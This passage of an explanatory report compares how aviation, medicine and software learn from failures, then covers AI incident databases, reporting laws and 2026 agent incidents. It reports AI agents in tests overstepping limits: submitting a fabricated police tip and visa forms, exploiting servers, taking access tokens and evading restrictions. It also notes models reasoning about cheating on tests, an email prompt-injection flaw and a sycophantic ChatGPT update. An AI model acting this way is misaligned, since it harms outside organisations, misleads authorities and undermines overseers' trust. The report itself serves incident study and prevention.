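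| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4, from 1988 | Computers that keep the plane within safe limits | 0.04 |

The first two rates are from the last years when those planes flew in large numbers, and the other two are from 2025. Crashes into terrain fell by 87 percent between the second generation and the third. Crashes after a loss of control fell by 91 percent between the third and the fourth.

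Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its planes make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. Airbus also left out the 2025 Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation plane, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. The fourth generation's rate of 0.04 per million comes from fewer than ten accidents in a decade, so one more would raise it noticeably. Airlines that can afford the newest planes may also have better training and fly to better airports.

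Jets of the same generation have apparently become safer to fly, so newer planes cannot explain all of the improvement. In 2005, when most jets were third-generation or newer, the rate for all jets was 0.39 fatal accidents per million flights. Third-generation jets now have a rate of 0.14. More reliable engines, collision warnings and better flight simulators may all have helped.

Learning from accidents also led to new safety technology, though. Engineers developed terrain warnings in response to crashes like that of TWA flight 514, and later reports helped improve them. According to the FAA, pilots' confidential reports and other shared data showed that the systems sometimes sounded when there was no danger, which taught crews to ignore them. The Safety Team introduced two measures to address this, and reports of false alerts fell. Nobody has shown how many crashes this prevented.

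AeroSafety World (2009) noted that most of the major aviation accidents of 2008 were of familiar types, including crashes into terrain and take-offs with the wing flaps in the wrong position. It asked why the industry was failing to benefit fully from what it already knew.

### Harm in hospitals

Harm to hospital patients is harder to count than crashes, so researchers estimate it by reading patients' records. *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan, Parry and colleagues, 2010) studied North Carolina because its hospitals had been unusually active in safety work since *To Err Is Human*. Reviewers examined 2,341 randomly chosen admissions to ten hospitals from 2002 to 2007, looking for signs of possible harm such as the use of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. They found 588 harms, or about 25 per 100 admissions, and judged 63 percent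 of them preventable. Fourteen of the 588 caused or contributed to a death.

The study found that the rate of harm fell by about 1 percent a year, with a margin of error from a 6 percent fall to a 4 percent rise, so the change could easily be chance. Over five years, that range compounds to between a 27 percent fall and a 22 percent rise, which rules out an improvement as large as aviation's but not a modest one. A second set of reviewers, from outside the hospitals, found that preventable harm fell by 8 percent a year, a result just short of statistical significance.

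*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Patients suffered at least one harmful event in 23.6 percent of admissions, and a preventable one in 6.8 percent. Seven patients died from harmful events, and the reviewers thought one of those deaths preventable. The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether hospitals have improved, though people often cite it as proof that they have not. Its reviewers judged only 23 percent of the harmful events preventable, while reviewers in North Carolina judged 63 percent preventable. This large gap probably reflects differences in the reviewers' standards more than differences between the hospitals.

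Other measurements are more encouraging. *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients* (Eldridge, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tracked 21 specific kinds of harm, such as falls and certain infections, in more than 3,000 American hospitals. Among heart-attack patients, these harms fell from 218 per 1,000 hospital stays in 2010 to 139 in 2019. Hospitals seem to have reduced some harms that they measured and targeted, but harm overall is still common. One reason may be that most of their investigations lead to weak corrective actions.

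### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is the usual example of a branch of medicine that learned from incidents. *To Err Is Human* put the death rate at about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s and one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s.

The work began with a study of near misses, *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), for which Cooper, Newbower and colleagues interviewed anaesthetists and collected 359 incidents of error or equipment failure they had seen. Many involved disconnected breathing tubes, wrong gas settings or swapped syringes. In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists also began to study closed malpractice claims, and in 1986 their professional society adopted standards for monitoring every patient. Devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath became routine. Manufacturers built machines that could not deliver a gas mixture with too little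 oxygen, a change that counts as a strong action on the scale hospitals use.

The size of the improvement is disputed. The lowest death rates come from studies of healthy patients. One such study, Eichhorn's *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (1989), found ten serious accidents in 757,000 anaesthetics before Harvard's hospitals adopted monitoring standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. If the accident rate had not changed, a result that good would still occur by chance about one time in five. Lagasse's *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002) included patients of all kinds and found about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 anaesthetics.

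A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have their blood oxygen monitored or not, and found no difference in deaths. Deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial this large could have missed a real benefit. Anaesthesia has very probably become safer, since older death rates were so much higher, but the rates fell less than the most quoted figures suggest, and no study shows which change caused the fall.

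### Which failures teach the most

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) used data on US airlines from 1983 to 1997 to test whether the mix of causes behind an airline's past accidents and incidents predicted its later accident rate. Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents afterwards. The paper's explanation is that people can settle for a simple answer such as "blame the pilot" when events are similar, but have to look deeper when they vary. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines, which had a narrow range of operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology.

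In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai used data on orbital launch attempts worldwide since the start of the space age to model how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected its chance of a failed launch. Past failures reduced that chance more than past successes did, and their benefit faded more slowly. In October 2002, for example, foam insulation broke off and hit a booster during the launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis*. The mission went well, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam struck the wing of *Columbia*, and seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return.

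Both studies are observational. An organisation that has just lost several rockets may improve because it gets more money, drops its worst design, or simply because its run of bad luck ends. The studies are still the most direct evidence that organisations learn from accidents, because they follow the same organisations over time and adjust for some other influences.

### Software makers

The largest set of figures on recurrence comes from FAIL, a database of software failures reported in the news. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to classify, from the news coverage, whether a similar failure had happened before. The model marked 85 percent of the 2,457 failures as recurring. It marked 77 percent as similar to an earlier failure at the same organisation, and 53 percent as similar to one at another organisation.

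These percentages probably overstate the failure to learn. "Similar" is a much looser standard than an equivalent cause. Journalists are more likely to cover a failure if it is part of a pattern. About half of the failures involved malicious intent, and attackers reuse methods that work. The model had only one article for 81 percent of the failures. The database also excludes failures that learning prevented, so it cannot show how often learning works.

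Interviews give a better idea of why failures recur. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) spoke to ten engineers who work on flight software at a national space research centre. All ten had seen the same kinds of failure more than once, and none knew of a formal process for learning from them. The researchers had expected to find good practice there, because a mistake can cause a mission to fail. When the engineers needed to know whether a problem had come up before, they asked the most senior engineer. He mentioned questionnaires meant to help teams review their failures, but none of the others knew of them. He also recalled a distraught project manager ringing about a satellite that would not start because of a fault he had fixed three months earlier.

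Some lessons lasted. The satellite failure led to a new test process. Another team wrote a guideline after a repeated fault, and the fault stopped because new staff followed it. But most lessons were in people's memories or scattered across wikis and meeting notes, and six of the ten engineers described losing knowledge when colleagues left. Earlier interviews with engineers in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and car making had similar findings. The study's sample is small, and two of the ten engineers were co-authors, although they took no part in the analysis.

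### Conditions for learning

Airlines have five advantages that might explain why they improved more than hospitals or software makers. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Condition | Airlines | Anaesthesia | Hospital wards | Software makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform equipment | A few types of plane | Similar machines and drugs | Varies widely | Almost every program differs |
| Visible failures | Yes | Usually, within minutes | Often hidden by illness | Often hidden |
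| Known denominator | Flights | Anaesthetics | Admissions | Rarely |
| Few operators | Yes | No | No | No |
| Regulator able to compel fixes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only in some industries |

The studies come closest to testing whether industries learn more when failures are visible. Madsen and Desai found that rocket makers learned more from failures than from successes, which suggests they would learn less from a failure they mistook for a success. There is also a strong inference that uniform equipment helps. Airlines could remove the suspect A320 software from thousands of planes within days because the planes were alike, whereas a lesson about one hospital's record system may not apply to another's.

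Industries can use a denominator, such as the number of hospital admissions, to measure whether a fix worked, but they still have to find one that does. Landrigan and colleagues could calculate harm per admission, yet the rate barely changed. No study tests whether having few operators helps, and anaesthesia became safer with thousands of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether regulators need to make safety measures compulsory. American anaesthetists set their own monitoring standards, and the Safety Team was voluntary. But the FAA made terrain warnings compulsory, and regulators in Europe and the United States had to order the grounding of A320s with the suspect software. Compulsion probably matters most when a fix is expensive or urgent, but none of these studies compares similar industries with and without it.

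Airlines have all five advantages, so their record cannot show which of them mattered. The engineers at the space centre suggested a sixth. Their colleagues who build satellite hardware keep a record of typical faults, but the software teams do not. The engineers said this is because a hardware mistake wastes money and is hard to undo, while people assume that software can simply be updated. One engineer disagreed that updating is so simple, because approval for a software update on the space station can take six months to a year.

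## Incident reporting for AI systems

People who work on AI safety are trying to build the kind of shared record that most software teams lack, using aviation as their main model. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. McGregor argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of its failures. As evidence that such records help, he cited air travel, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, though newer planes account for part of the drop.

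### What the databases borrowed

McGregor took the idea of a searchable archive of accidents and near misses from aviation. He also drew on computer security, where a public list gives every known flaw its own number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Someone about to launch a translation feature can search the database for "translate" and find the case of a social media user who was arrested after software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them".

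An NTSB record rests on flight data and expert analysis. The AI Incident Database has no comparable investigators and began with just over 1,000 articles from the popular, trade and academic press. It lists the two 737 MAX crashes as incident number 3, for which it held 18 articles. Journalists covering those crashes could draw on official investigations, but most AI failures have none, so the press knows only what the victims or the company choose to tell it.

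The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar AI Incidents Monitor, which also relies on news articles. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that neither collection contains the logs, system details or information about tools that would show why a system failed. Both can sort incidents by industry or type of harm, but they can describe causes only broadly. Suppose the same model of self-driving car crashes twice, once because it did not detect another car braking and once because it misread a stop sign. A news-based database may file both as collisions with injuries, although each would need a different fix.

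News coverage also misses failures that no journalist hears about. In May 2026, during a security test, Google's Gemini model guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Journalists write most about dramatic failures, so McGregor treats the number of articles about an incident as a sign of public interest in it.

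### One event, four definitions

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a good test of what counts as an incident. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tests them partly as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. It submitted the form without a name or contact details. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

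| Definition | What has to happen | Does the tip qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | AI "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm" | Probably, as a near miss |
| OECD "incident" | AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights | Probably not, but it is a "hazard" |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | AI directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | No |
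| California SB 53 "critical safety incident" | One of four specific events involving a highly capable model | No |

The first two definitions cover much the same events, but the OECD puts those that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" in a separate class, hazards, while the database groups them with the harmful ones. A false murder tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and only a spam label seems to have prevented this.

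The two legal definitions are much narrower. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth, the only one that requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

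If the tip had reached detectives and they had arrested the wrong person, the arrest would have been an incident under the OECD's definition, and perhaps a serious one if it had happened in Europe. It still would not have met California's definition. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would count under the first three definitions but not the fourth, which was written for a different kind of danger.

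### Reporting duties in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, together with the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the other rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay did not formally move Article 73, but the reporting duty has little to apply to until the rules defining high-risk systems take effect.

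A separate article covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, and has applied since August 2025. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the accompanying code of practice asked companies for the "chain of events" and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis.

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline | Covers events that harmed nobody? |
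|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 (high-risk systems) | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or widespread breaches | No |
| EU Article 55 (most capable general models) | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only deception of the developer |
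| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Much as in California, on which New York modelled its law |
| White House directive | October 2026 | None announced | Apparently yes |

On the day Anthropic disclosed the police tip and similar cases, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must notify the people affected by security incidents involving their models and fix the problem. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Twenty visa applications seem to have prompted the declaration. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted them through the State Department's public website between May and August, and the department processed none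 of them. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the declaration was the task force's first "action".

None of the statutes would have required Anthropic to report the tip or the visa forms. This is a large gap for rules inspired by aviation, since the lessons from the Aviation Safety Reporting System come mainly from events in which nobody was hurt.

Another limit of the deadlines is that they start only when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. Anthropic found the police tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. If the tip had qualified, only those nine days would have counted. Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline and missed New York's 72-hour deadline by about six days.

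### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on other people's servers by exploiting simple flaws, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. In one case, a model could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used the script to copy its own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands. In another, a model doing a statistics project took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying.

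Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around the obstacle instead of stopping. That does not explain the police tip, since nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". In the terms used for other software, this was a dangerous specification. It listed the harmful actions someone had thought of, which did not include sending a tip to a murder inquiry, and the model was then set to work on random live web pages.

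Detection was the weakest part. Anthropic had been searching its records since at least July, when it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read and did, but missed a group from exercises in which models also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August, while gathering material for outside investigators, and found a fourth break-in from January.

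The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found no other case as severe as the four. The police tip came to light less than three weeks after that report. A search for the worst cases may well miss a politely worded form, so a clean result is weak evidence about milder behaviour. Claude may also share the blind spots of the model it is reviewing, though no person could have read 9.2 million transcripts.

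Anthropic's corrective actions can be ranked on the scale hospitals use:

- **Strong:** it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, and moved some public tests offline or stopped running them.
- **Medium:** it built tools to block such behaviour and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with tighter containment.
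- **Weak or uncertain:** it changed how it trains the models, while acknowledging that training alone is not yet enough.

This is a better mix than most of the hospital investigations produced. The new tools blocked every case in the report when the company tested them, but it already knew about those cases, so the result does not show how the tools would handle a new one. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders only during tests, because customers' agents still use the web, as they are meant to.

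The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and objected to receiving fabricated information presented as coming from someone who knew something about a killing. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's AI testing centre and now works at Transluce, an AI oversight group, welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave fewer details for the same reason. NASA also removes names from pilots' reports, but its analysts have seen the originals, whereas outsiders have only Anthropic's word that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

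### What an investigator needs from the logs

Ezell and colleagues describe what someone would need to check such an account. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task and the tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent noticed or interpreted information, made decisions or acted. They use "cognitive" only to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do. The Philadelphia tip might involve all three: training that rewards finishing a task, instructions that did not mention forms, and a failure to consider that real detectives might read the result.

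Testing these explanations requires evidence that the developer holds. Ezell and colleagues distinguish information that every incident report should include from information that developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the code around it, with times and identifiers |
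| The system | Exact version and settings, links to public documentation | Training methods and data, test results, a log of changes between versions |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What it tried to do with them, what came back, how it gained access, any errors |

Logs of an agent's reasoning are especially useful because many models write out intermediate steps before they act. OpenAI's models, for example, wrote about cheating on a programming test before they did it. The written reasoning does not always match what produced the action, so investigators should check it against other evidence, as they would a witness statement. They may also need to rerun the incident, which requires the same version of the model and sometimes access to its inner workings.

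A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could have let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after outside researchers reported it. Public accounts establish that the filters did not catch the email, but not whether the model failed to identify the instructions as an attacker's or identified them and followed them anyway. These faults need different repairs, and without the logs nobody outside the company can tell whether Microsoft's fix addressed the right one.

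Developers often delete logs to save money and protect privacy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if they broke its rules, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. The company found the police tip after 72 days, so the 30-day default would already have erased the evidence. Keeping everything would expose many private conversations. As a compromise, the researchers propose keeping complete logs for a limited period, extending that period when someone reports an incident, and keeping logs longer wherever an agent can spend money or use people's accounts.

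### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices are the only field in which mandatory incident reporting already covers many AI products, because the FDA's ordinary rules apply to them. Researchers found 113 recalls of 40 AI-enabled devices in the agency's records. Software problems accounted for 85 of the recalls, or 75 percent, compared with 7.7 percent of all device recalls between 1992 and 1998. This comparison makes the older devices look better than it should, because many AI products are little more than software and have few other parts that could fail.

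The 40 devices averaged almost three recalls each. This might mean that the first repair often did not work, or equally that a company recalled several versions or found unrelated faults. A software recall also does not show that the AI was at fault. A program that detects strokes on a scan can fail because it was trained on data from unrepresentative patients, or because it attaches the right result to the wrong name. The second fault could occur in any hospital program, but a recall count does not distinguish between them.

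### Deaths linked to chatbots

The best-known deaths that people attribute to recent AI systems are suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February. She alleged that the company had designed its characters in a way that made children emotionally dependent on them, and that it lacked adequate safeguards for a child who talked about suicide. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the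 boy's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market without enough safety testing. OpenAI replied in November that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The same month, other plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company, four of them over suicides. None of the suits over chatbots and suicide had reached a verdict by early 2026.

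Both sides' factual claims in the Raine case could be true, because a program can recommend a helpline 100 times and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation. The courts have far better evidence than they had about the Therac-25 or Toyota's throttles, since the conversation survives in writing. But a transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the program, which the "but for" test of causation depends on.

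Individual cases also give little idea of chatbots' overall effect on suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. In a group that large, some people will die whatever a chatbot writes, and a good answer may save others. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk even slightly across the group, they could cause or prevent more deaths than have been identified in individual cases, and lawsuits would not reveal this effect.

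A suicide to which a chatbot contributed could count as a serious incident under EU law, where an indirect link is enough, but it would not count as a critical safety incident under California law. From July 2027, a separate Californian law will require companies that run companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but it will not require them to report deaths.

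### How well the aviation model fits

In some ways, aviation's methods of learning from incidents suit AI better than they suit most other software. Every copy of a model version is identical, so a lesson about one copy applies to all, and a developer can replace that version for every user within days. Agents also leave written records of their actions, much as planes leave flight recorder data.

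The usual objection to incident reporting for AI systems is that models change too fast. Developers replace them every few months, and a new version may behave differently for reasons the developers do not understand. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes which "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused the problem in combination. A finding about one model's behavior may therefore be out of date by the time anyone publishes it.

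But the most useful lessons from 2026 were about the testing arrangements, which change more slowly. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August that the model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Google's test in May and Anthropic's tests since January had also let models reach real websites. All three needed the same precaution, much as other airlines needed the warning that one crew could have given before TWA flight 514 crashed. If Google had made its case public in May, Anthropic and the institute might have checked their own tests sooner.

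The lack of an agreed denominator is a harder problem. Airlines count flights, but nobody has settled whether to count an AI system's conversations, tasks or hours of work. Anthropic's figures show how much this choice affects the rate. Its first search found three break-ins among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. A wider search brought the total to four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The rate appears to fall by a factor of more than 2,500, even though the company had found another break-in. The British institute's rate, for a broader class of actions, was one run in five. These rates describe different situations, and the most meaningful would probably be the rate among runs in which the model could reach the internet and had a reason to attack something. Developers could calculate that rate from their records, but outsiders relying on news articles could not.

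Liability also discourages reporting. Pilots who report to NASA get some protection from penalties, whereas an AI company that publishes a frank analysis of an incident may give future plaintiffs evidence against it. Ezell and colleagues note that legal uncertainty makes even keeping detailed records risky. The White House task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This resembles the FAA's waiver for pilots, but that waiver does not cover accidents. A company that chose to release a product despite known dangers also differs from a pilot who misheard a clearance, and a waiver that protected the company from lawsuits by bereaved families would go much further than anything in aviation.

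The most serious difference is that no public body is responsible for investigating AI incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a research group that tests AI models, to examine the break-ins with access to transcripts and staff. For the British exercise, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a report on the institute's website that Anthropic describes as independent. That report was independent of Anthropic, but the institute had designed the exercise and left internet access on, so it had to examine its own decisions, as the FAA did at Palmdale. METR is in a better position because it did not run the tests, but it still works under an agreement with the company it is investigating. A company could also decline to sign such an agreement and investigate itself, a choice that airlines do not have after a crash under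 Annex 13.
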